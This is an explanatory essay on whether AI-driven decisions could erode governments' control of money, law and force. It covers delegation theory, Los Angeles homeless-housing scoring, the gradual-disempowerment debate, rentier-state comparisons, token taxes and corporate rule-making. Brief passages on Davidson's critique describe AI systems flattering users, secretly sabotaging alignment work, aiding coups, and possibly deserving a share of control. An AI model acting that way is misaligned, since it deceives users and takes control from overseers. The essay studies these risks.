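# Whether AI-driven decision-making could erode the state's political control of money, law and military force

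## State control of money, law and force

Political control is the ability of elected or otherwise recognised public authorities to set, check and reverse decisions made in the state's name. It matters most for money, law and the use of force. Governments and their large suppliers are handing more of the decisions in these areas to artificial intelligence (AI). This could weaken political control even if no parliament repeals a law and nobody stages a coup, though whether it will is disputed.

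Democratic control is political control that is accountable to citizens through elections, legislatures, courts and public scrutiny. A dictatorship can have firm political control without democratic control.

A state controls money by issuing the currency, setting the short-term interest rate that influences borrowing, supervising banks, collecting taxes and spending the proceeds. Usually a central bank manages the currency and interest rates, while a finance ministry and a legislature handle tax and spending.

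Legislatures make law, and ministers and agencies fill in the detail by regulation. Officials apply the law, for example when a tax inspector queries a return or a benefits office turns down a claim, and courts judge disputes about it. At each stage somebody has discretion, meaning room to judge how, or whether, a rule or order applies to a particular case.

Force means command of the armed forces and the police. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within its territory. Others, such as security guards, may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber also argued that modern states began when monarchs gathered the means of administration, war and finance into their own hands, taking them from people who had held them in their own right.

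### Delegation and effective control

Every government delegates some of these powers. It lets a person, body, firm or machine decide within limits and keeps the right to take that power back. Central banks set interest rates without daily instructions from ministers, agencies write safety standards, and contractors feed armies and run prisons. States have always delegated, so delegation alone does not show that their control is eroding.

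The British government can temporarily take back control of monetary policy from the Bank of England. *Part II Monetary Policy* of the Bank of England Act (1998) allows the Treasury to give the Bank directions on monetary policy, by order, if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case.

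The economists Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of central bank independence in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. A bank has goal independence if it chooses its final aims and instrument independence if it chooses the means. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its aims. In Britain, the Treasury must define price stability at least once every twelve months, as HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit* explains. The definition is currently 2% inflation, and the Bank's committee picks the interest rate that should deliver it. More generally, goal control means choosing what to achieve, and instrument control means choosing the steps. A state can give up much of its instrument control and still govern, provided it keeps control of the goals.

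The legal right to decide is a different thing again from the power to decide in practice. Formal authority is the legal right. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and have the change carried out. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of how the two separate. A superior holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate proposes one. With probability E the superior learns enough to judge for herself, and she then picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. With probability e the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal. If he knows and she does not, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind would probably turn out worse. Before counting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

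E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far his interests overlap with hers. The subordinate really decides in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. Suppose she looks properly into one case in ten and he is informed in nine out of ten. He then decides 81% of the time, without holding any formal authority.

Rubber-stamping is often sensible. If α is close to 1, the superior loses very little by it, and Aghion and Tirole argue that the best-run organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. They note that a president controls only a small number of the decisions the executive branch makes. When α is low, however, the superior approves decisions that serve someone else's ends. The model is about people, but little of its arithmetic requires the subordinate to be a person. It does assume that the superior knows roughly how well the subordinate's aims match hers,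 and an official who relies on software may not know this.

### How AI enters a decision

Software can take over a decision by degrees, and engineers have tried to measure those degrees for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these efforts to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a recent scale with five levels, each named for the role left to the user. The paper illustrates these levels with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

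- As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research, and the software suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- As a **collaborator**, the user edits a shared plan, splits the work with the software and can take over its part at any time.
- As a **consultant**, the user comments on work that the software plans and carries out, and can pause it, but may have no means of taking over.
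- As an **approver**, the user hears from the software only when it needs permission for a risky step.
- As an **observer**, the user watches.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, so the model and its tools can stay the same throughout the example. If they are right, a government does not have to cede more control merely because the software has improved, since someone has to configure the system to have more autonomy.

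AI's most limited role in public offices is to advise. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes a system for planning departments in which the AI assists and the planner remains the main actor. Even in this role, AI can make serious mistakes. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of British public servants, a participant recalled a social worker who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different. She noticed because she read it, and otherwise her client might have received the wrong care plan.

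The default recommendation is a higher rung, where a decision-support system ranks, predicts or recommends and a person formally decides. The person can agree with a click, but disagreeing takes time and perhaps a written reason. People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This is the rung at which people can keep formal authority but lose effective control without anyone noticing, because a human name still appears on every decision.

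At the highest level of automation, the system acts and nobody reviews the individual case. Some human oversight, meaning a person's ability to review, correct or stop an automated decision, may still exist there in a looser form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people "in the loop", who approve each decision; "on the loop", who watch and step in on exceptions; and "over the loop", who set objectives and look at overall results. People who approve each decision start rubber-stamping when volumes rise, those who watch lose their vigilance, and those who look only at overall results find out late that the system has harmed an individual.

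AI agents give software a larger role in decisions. An ordinary chatbot returns a single answer, while an agent plans and carries out a chain of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. By late 2026 businesses are deploying agents at scale. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that some experienced programmers who supervise agents that plan and write code assume the code is correct once it passes its tests. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments already use AI more broadly to help allocate resources, and that it increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and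 electoral systems.

### Four questions, and a city that allocates housing

Delegation becomes erosion when the way back closes, and formal authority is a poor guide to whether it has. Better to ask four things about what happens in practice:

1. Can a public authority still set the goal?
2. Can it understand the decision, well enough to tell a good one from a bad one?
3. Can it reverse the decision and make the reversal stick?
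4. Does somebody in public office have to answer for it?

The answers may differ. Los Angeles is a fair place to test them because it comes close to letting software allocate housing.

Los Angeles County has more than 75,000 homeless people. It has 22,266 units of permanent housing for them, most of which already have tenants, according to Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, a joint agency of city and county, has rationed the rest using a 35-item questionnaire that produces a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. For years, people who scored 8 or more queued in order of score for housing with support services, and human "matchers" made the final pairing. For shelter beds, the agency planned to have software match people with vacancies from July 2025, starting with more than half of some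 11,000 beds, according to LAist's *How a new real-time database could match LA's unhoused people*. "We're gonna let the computer do a lot of that thinking," an agency official told its commissioners. The questionnaire uses simple arithmetic, not AI, so its faults can't be blamed on AI.

The public authorities do fairly well on goals. The agency and the county wrote the criteria for shelter beds, which favour people who have to leave other shelters, the highly vulnerable and those who have waited longest. But technical choices can also set goals. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers about an AI system that would assign each person to a queue to maximise the number who escape homelessness. The policymakers were open to such a tool, but only alongside human decision-makers. One version of the system gave racial groups equal rates of housing, and another gave them equal rates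 of success in leaving homelessness. A single policy can very rarely do both, so somebody has to choose, and Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science for deciding which goal a government should optimise. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) adds that under severe scarcity any priority rule leaves some group worse off, and that the structure of the rule determines how much worse. A programmer who chooses that structure therefore makes part of a political decision, probably without thinking of it as one.

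People only partly understand the scoring system. Anyone can add up a score of 11, but nobody can tell from a single score how results differ between racial and ethnic groups. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that in 2021 the system placed 39% of white adults in the most vulnerable group, compared with 33% of Black adults and 35% of Latino adults. Applicants know even less because the agency withholds some details of the process, partly to stop people gaming it.

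The city came closest to failing on reversal, the ability to stop using the tool. By early 2023 the agency planned to drop the questionnaire, but it had no replacement, so it carried on using it. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reported that federal rules tie certain housing funds to having some system of prioritisation, so the agency could not simply do without a ranking. It was entitled to drop the tool but for a time could not do so. It later regained some control by adopting a revised questionnaire and using the score to determine eligibility instead of a place in the queue.

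The agency was accountable to two superiors, and Aghion and Tirole list having several superiors among the things that strengthen a subordinate's position. Even so, in April 2025 the elected county supervisors voted unanimously to set up their own housing department and move $300 million out of the agency, Smart Cities Dive reported. Elected politicians took back delegated power, as the theory of delegation predicts. But a vote on an agency's budget is a blunt remedy that does nothing directly for Chantel Jones, a homeless woman whose score, the Los Angeles Times found, was too low to qualify her for subsidised permanent housing.

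### Who could lose control

The claim that "we" might lose control to AI doesn't specify who "we" are. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking who has it and at what level. A minister who no longer chooses individual tenants may still run housing policy, and one group can gain control when another loses it.

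Citizens lose control when elections, courts and public scrutiny stop constraining the people in office, who may become more powerful at the same time. Elected officials lose control when they still sign decisions that an agency, supplier or piece of software has in effect already made. All humans lose control when no person or group, including ministers and company owners, can still steer the outcome. This can happen without any AI gaining control, as in Chin and colleagues' example of courts swamped with fake evidence.

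The four main views about AI and the state differ over which of these losses to expect. On the first, institutions drift once they no longer need people, and all humans eventually lose, including those who seemed to be winning along the way. Proponents call this process gradual disempowerment. On the second, private firms take over functions of the state. Their owners and managers gain, while elected officials lose power and citizens lose the influence they had through those officials. On the third, rulers gain and citizens lose, so political control grows stronger as democratic control fails. On the fourth, institutions and human authority hold. Defenders of this view can accept that an agency sometimes gets stuck with a tool it wants to drop, as Los Angeles did, and still expect those who govern and their voters to get their way in the end.

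## The view that institutions drift once they no longer need people

Governments and markets treat people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if AI ended that dependence, institutions would drift away from what people want, even with laws and elections still in place. This could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI system seeking power. The paper came out in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a shorter version that July, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

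Parts of the argument are older. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2019 that machine learning would make society better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could end in a slow-rolling catastrophe. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, wrote in 2021 about a "production web" of automated companies, and he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell returned to it in 2023. Companies in the web automate to act faster, and they prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the web supplies itself, and no company in it has a commercial reason to look after people. In 2024 Critch guessed that there was a 50% chance of human extinction through a gradual handover of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add an account of the state and of how problems in the economy and culture would worsen its own.

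### The steps of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and that nothing guarantees this will continue. They call an institution "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, borrowing the word AI researchers use for software that does what its users want.

People deliberately keep institutions aligned with their interests when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because companies need workers and customers, treasuries need taxpayers and armies need soldiers. Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. A coffee farmer doesn't have to care about a customer in Chicago to supply them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than elections, and that it is easy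 to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to humans. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate and why. AI increasingly does both. If it becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, displaced workers would have no next job to move up to.

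Competition then rewards those who delegate to AI. A firm that insists on close human supervision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. It also pays more, because human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. Workers and employers who expect automation stop paying for training, which makes automation more likely. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals, and rulers may like AI officials because they take no bribes and build no power base of their own. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), which says that "what is effective becomes mandatory". The pressure is stronger, though, on a chip maker or an air force, which a rival can bankrupt or defeat, than on a benefits office, which only has to meet its budget.

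AI would also act on the bad incentives that institutions already have. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, even though it relied on human lobbyists, some of whom presumably had qualms about the work.

The last step in the argument is that failures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, instead of each system checking the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People's living standards recover, but they now rely for money on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this change from an economic problem to a political one "shifting the burden". They argue that if all three systems drift together, people could lose all ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

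### Taxes, soldiers and courts

For the state in particular, Kulveit and colleagues describe three channels through which ordinary people have a hold over their rulers.

Tax is the most familiar way that states depend on their citizens. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has a selfish reason to educate them, keep them healthy and stay on reasonable terms with them. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they needed revenue and recruits.

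A hypothetical budget shows how a general strike could lose its force if AI replaced people as the main source of tax revenue. Suppose a government has revenue of 100, of which 75 comes from people's work and spending. A strike that halves this part costs the government 37.5, more than a third of its income, so it will probably negotiate. If taxes on AI profits supply 90 instead, the same strike halves the remaining 10 and costs 5, which the government can absorb. Even if total revenue then rises tenfold in the same proportions, the strikers can withhold 50, but the government still has 950 to spend.

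The example assumes, however, that strikers can't affect the AI profits. If AI companies earn their money by selling to the same households, a boycott affects the 90 as well. People would then keep some leverage as customers after losing it as workers. The production web matters to the argument because people would lose this remaining leverage only when AI companies sold mostly to each other and to the state.

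People also have influence over the state because it needs them to staff its security forces. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its secret police. Police and soldiers come from the population, so a government that mistreats the population too badly risks a mutiny, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow the government. Individuals can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop a protest before it forms.

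People draft, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion in doing so. If AI takes over much of this work, Kulveit and colleagues fear that the law will be applied with less discretion and become so complicated that nobody can use it without an AI system to explain it. The legal channel is the weakest of their three as it stands. Tax law is already too complicated for most taxpayers, who hire accountants, and a good AI adviser might leave them better placed than they are today.

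### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Elections go on, crime is low and public services work, while politicians ask AI systems what to legislate and even what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because the state treats them as a security risk.

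The relative version would be hard to spot, since most of the usual statistics would improve. Wages could rise too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered the share would raise pay. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A decade of rising pay is therefore compatible with both their account and the opposite one.

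Neither degree of loss is necessarily permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet that condition. Los Angeles, for example, depended on a scoring tool it wanted to drop, but eventually replaced it.

### Would AI profits work like oil?

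A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and so depends little on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as their main real-world evidence for the tax channel. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays based on the same comparison, argues that states and companies that earn their money from AI would stop investing in people, as some oil states have. The idea goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that a government with enough oil money could buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents without asking taxpayers for anything. Later writers turned this into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

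Political scientists have spent decades testing this view. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico has successfully become a democracy. A pooled analysis of 29 studies found that oil had a nontrivial and robust negative effect on democracy. However, the effect seems to date only from the 1970s, and it concerns countries that were already autocracies. For existing democracies, the results conflict. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms the rest.

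Some researchers doubt even the effect on autocracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, looked at changes within each country over long periods, because countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. In a 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals "is not associated with the undermining of democracy". Ross answers one form of this doubt by arguing that bad government reduces drilling because it keeps investors away. If oil did no harm, he reasons, the worst-governed countries should have less of it. Smith and Waldner think the resource curse is real only among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that oil arguably paid for decades of Venezuelan democracy and that Mexico and Indonesia democratised while producing a lot of it.

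Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and it put the money into a fund that benefits most of its citizens. AI revenue would also reach many countries that are already democracies, and there is little evidence that oil ruins such countries. If we consider only governments' reduced dependence on taxes, the comparison with oil gives more reason to worry about people living under autocrats, who might wait longer for democracy, than about Danes or Canadians.

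Oil states also show that rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still look after them. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had the same autocrat from the 1970s on. By 2010 deaths among young children had fallen to 9 per thousand births in Oman but were still at 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which leads rulers to spend on welfare when it is credible. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat. That answer is fair, but it depends on rulers no longer needing soldiers, rather than no longer needing taxes. Oil states are a poor guide to that possibility because they can hire more police but have never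 been able to do without them, and the Shah of Iran fell in 1979 with plenty of oil money but too few people on his side.

There is a further difficulty, which is that a state lives off AI only if it can tax AI. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model this for the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. They write the budget deficit before interest payments, as a share of the economy, as

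b = s_E − τ_L × s_L − τ_K × (1 − s_L) − τ_c × (1 − s_E) − τ̃.

Here s_E is spending on public services and s_L is labour's share of income. The tax rates on labour, capital and consumption are τ_L, τ_K and τ_c, and τ̃ stands for everything else. When one percentage point of income moves from labour to capital, the state loses tax at rate τ_L and gains tax at rate τ_K. If those rates are, say, 40% and 20%, each point that moves widens the deficit by 0.2 points.

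In the main scenario, AI takes over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit still widens by nearly one percentage point if public services keep up with what people want. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points. Even then, the public finances can get worse if foreigners own the capital, because income paid abroad escapes consumption tax and perhaps capital tax.

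A European government in this position is short of money and depends on its wage earners as much as ever, so it isn't a rentier state. To live off AI, it would have to raise taxes on AI profits, which takes legislation that voters and companies would both notice. The scenario covers only modest automation, and if AI did almost all the work, there would be few wages left to tax. Still, drift alone doesn't move a country from relying on wage taxes to relying on AI revenue, except perhaps in the few countries that host the AI companies.

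### Davidson's objections

The AI researcher Tom Davidson gives the most thorough criticism of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), though he describes his notes as rough and likes much of the paper he is criticizing. He thinks the convincing versions of the story are really about either misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what its users want, or power concentrated in a few human hands.

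He begins with ownership. If AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but some of them still own the companies, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners. Even if they did earn wages, their pay would fall to the cost of running them because it would be so easy to make more of them, and governments could tax that pay at more than 50%. He sees no competitive reason for AI to own anything, since an investor can stay competitive by letting an AI system make money for him unsupervised.

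Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, had argued the opposite that January, using the landed aristocracy as his example. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned nearly all capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, even in countries that had no revolution. The new wealth was in factories and railways, which they understood poorly. They could not buy a share of everything, because most of the growth was in new firms that, like start-ups today, needed little outside money.

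Millidge's central claim is that if existing owners capture only part of the new value in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. Owners who lose 1% of their share per round still have half of it after 69 rounds, while those who lose 50% have about 3% left after five. Millidge thinks that existing owners today keep less than half of new value. But Millidge leaves out any value that flows back to them from the newcomers, and assumes that the newcomers are AI systems able to hold property.

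Commenters on the essay challenged this assumption. One wrote that well-aligned AI would be more like an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats' share of industrialists and workers were all devoted to making the aristocrats richer. Another noted that the heirs of European nobles are still doing rather well. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals, and expects such AI to come from mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

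His better argument doesn't require AI to have property rights. Shareholders already have little control over managers, who know more about the business and care more about it. If AI systems manage companies, human owners may keep legal ownership but make none of the decisions. They would be in the position of the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, and how well they did would depend on how far the AI's aims overlap with theirs. Davidson makes the same point about misalignment from a different starting point.

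Davidson accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens may neglect them, but he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose power too. A few countries lead in AI, a few companies build the best systems, and perhaps dozens of people run them. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them when they are about to lose control, and they have strong reason to listen. He thinks so few players, dealing with each other repeatedly, can cooperate to avoid ruinous competition, and that AI could help them negotiate and keep agreements. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also worries more about AI-enabled coups, because they would concentrate power further.

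The best reply to this comes from Davidson's own notes, where he tries to make the opposing case as strong as he can. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. In this scenario, products that flatter their users sell better than truthful ones. People who hand more to AI get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that excuse doing so, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that an AI's pointless projects are as worthy as anyone's. Honest advice is still for sale, but fewer people want it each year. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. The argument works because there are many players and the AI is slightly misaligned, so it keeps his main point about alignment but drops the assumption that a few dozen people decide.

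He doubts that slight misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would work on the problem for years. Either they are good enough to help, in which case each improvement makes the next one easier, or they are secretly sabotaging the work, which is the older worry about power-seeking AI. He allows for a middle case, in which AI systems want only to score well on each task and neither help nor hinder.

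Davidson also asks why handing over decisions should count as a loss. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could get them more of what they want than they could alone. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. One commenter on Millidge's essay goes further, saying that AI systems might deserve a share of control over the future, as children do. For a state, though, Davidson's argument leaves out whose wishes the AI follows. A system perfectly aligned with a president would not reassure the opposition. Citizens also want to be able to change their minds and their government, which a handover may not allow even if it works well at first. Davidson's remedy is to give everybody an AI that represents their political interests, but a government would have to permit it.

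His last objection is that most of the work should wait. Coups and sudden AI takeovers may leave no chance to react, but a gradual loss is visible as it happens, and later researchers will have better tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) disputes this for armed forces, where humans may lose control in steps too small to detect until they have already ceded authority. Time is also most useful while people still have leverage. In the budget example, the public can threaten a costly strike if it notices the problem when AI supplies 20% of revenue, but not if it notices only at 90%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by contrast, criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalls or adoption is slow, there may be a great deal of time.

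Which premise matters most depends on who is supposed to lose influence. For ordinary citizens to lose it, being needed must protect them more than votes and constitutions do. The oil evidence gives this some support in autocracies and little in established democracies, but it includes no case of a ruler who can do without soldiers. For everyone to lose influence, including ministers and billionaires, there must be more than competition and drift. The AI systems must also fail, at least slightly and for a long time, to do what their owners want. Davidson is right that Kulveit and colleagues give little argument for this, and without it a small group of people would remain firmly in control.

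### Taxes, funds and ways to keep count

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI systems' ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue more heavily, making democratic procedures quicker and more representative, and creating AI delegates that argue for individual people. They expect restrictions to serve mainly as stopgaps, because each one sacrifices some profit, which gives somebody a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind.

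The most detailed tax proposal comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies bill by the token. A token tax is a surcharge on that bill: at 10%, a company that charges a customer $1 pays the government ten cents. To show why governments might need it, Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

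(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, a rise in α from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts the ceiling from about 46% of GDP to under 10%.

The companies that run the data centres would check the bills. They would first count tokens from outside the model, then use average rates for that type of model if this failed, and inspect the system's inner workings only as a last resort. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI rather than where the developer has its headquarters. This would help with the foreign profits that escape tax in the model by Bastani and colleagues. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their proposal, including firms that run a model on their own machines and so receive no bill, and AI superpowers that might veto the tax.

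They also hope that a token tax would protect citizens from disempowerment, but this logic is shaky because more revenue from AI is what makes a state resemble an oil state. The design partly addresses this problem by taxing only final consumption and exempting sales between businesses. The tax therefore raises money only while people are buying, so a government that relied on it would still need prosperous customers.

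Ownership might do more than taxation. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses social automation funds alongside proposals to give every citizen company shares ("universal basic capital") and to have the public take equity in fast-growing AI firms. Shares held in people's own names address Davidson's worry about concentrated wealth and are harder to withdraw than a monthly payment, though a state that controlled the police and the courts could still confiscate them.

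None of these remedies measures how far the drift has already gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and AI's role in courts and security forces. Several of these measure how much people use AI rather than how much control they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection with the example of programmers, who may let AI write all their code and feel more capable as a result.

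In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use a closer measure of power, based on decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition, a concept from the mathematics of voting, is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. It is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. They track the number, size and membership of these minimal coalitions.

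For example, on a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If two seats go to AI systems, only one of the ten is still all human, so the three people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree. If a third seat goes to AI, the remaining people cannot decide anything alone. Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of change AI enfranchisement. AI can also reduce human agency if people drop out of decision-making roles, or if AI selects which options the decision-makers see. A government that only counted seats on the board would miss this last change.

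In Moon and Boudreaux's model, erosion is complete when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a small group of people rather than machines. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, and regular checks on whether an organisation could still return to human decision-making. Their model offers a way to measure erosion, but nobody has yet used it to show that a particular state is losing control.

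The closest available evidence from real use concerns individuals rather than institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for signs that the user's beliefs, values or actions are no longer quite their own. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reports that such conversations are rare but becoming more common. They mostly involve people who repeatedly ask Claude to guide them through personal and emotional decisions. Users tend to like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on them. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that institutions could be affected through work, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing results that reflect human values less well. This is a hypothesis, and personal decisions are very different from those made in a finance ministry.

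A cheaper test would suit governments better. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests planting some cases that a human overseer should reject among the real ones and counting how many get through. A commenter points out that even catching every planted error may achieve nothing if the institution is slow to act on the overseer's warnings or fears the liability of admitting a problem.

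## The view that private firms take over functions of the state

On a second view, the companies that run AI models, clouds (rented computing power) and online platforms come to set rules, settle disputes and shape security decisions that used to belong to governments. Their owners do well, whereas gradual disempowerment could eventually leave everyone worse off, including the owners of AI companies. The companies don't have to seize these functions, because people sensibly choose a company's service when it works better than the public one, and the public one then declines.

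### Firms as rule-makers

In *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* (LPE Project, 2017), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale describes firms taking over state functions as a shift from territorial to functional sovereignty. A company with functional sovereignty rules over an activity, such as letting rooms or selling goods online, rather than over a territory as a state does. Pasquale argues that the biggest digital firms are no longer just participants in their markets, because they control the terms on which everyone else may sell. He imagines Airbnb's data replacing city housing regulators, and star ratings on LinkedIn replacing the licences that governments require for some jobs, but he presents both as ambitions that had not yet been achieved.

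Pasquale uses a broad definition of government from the legal scholar Robert Lee Hale, who thought it existed wherever one group could tell others what to do and penalise them for refusing. By that definition, Amazon governs merchants who can't afford to leave it.

Amazon's power grows partly through network effects, since the site becomes more useful to buyers as more sellers join, and vice versa. Disputes give buyers another reason to use Amazon, because a regular customer with a complaint can threaten to take years of spending elsewhere, while somebody who bought once from an unknown website cannot. American law has also made it harder for consumers to sue as a group and has let companies send complaints to private arbitration. Small claims courts are overwhelmed, so buyers take their complaints to Amazon, and Pasquale thinks this weakens the public system further.

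Governments have sometimes offered to hand public powers to companies. When Amazon invited bids for its second headquarters, Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion in income taxes paid by its workers. Stonecrest, a city in Georgia, offered to split off 345 acres as a new town, where Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, might be mayor. These were only offers, but they suggest that a mayor short of revenue will give up a lot for jobs.

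The historian Jill Lepore describes the rise of an "artificial state" in an essay, *The Artificial State* (Lepore, 2024), and in her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. She defines it as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai's review, *Rule by automation*, 2026). In an NSPR interview, *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she calls it the successor to liberal democracy. She argues that corporations own public debate and take over many of the state's functions, and that the result is "government by machine instead of government by consent".

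Lepore thinks most of this happened by accident. The pollster George Gallup sent people door to door, and later pollsters did no harm by telephoning instead because it was cheaper. Political campaigns then began using data to find out what they had once learned by talking to constituents. As Kavenna explains in *The Ghost in the Machine*, Lepore objects when "prediction by calculation" replaces democratic deliberation. Even a good prediction of what voters want is not consent, because nobody has asked them and they have had no chance to argue or change their minds. Lepore sees something more deliberate from the 2010s on, when some Silicon Valley leaders came to regard themselves as unaccountable to any government.

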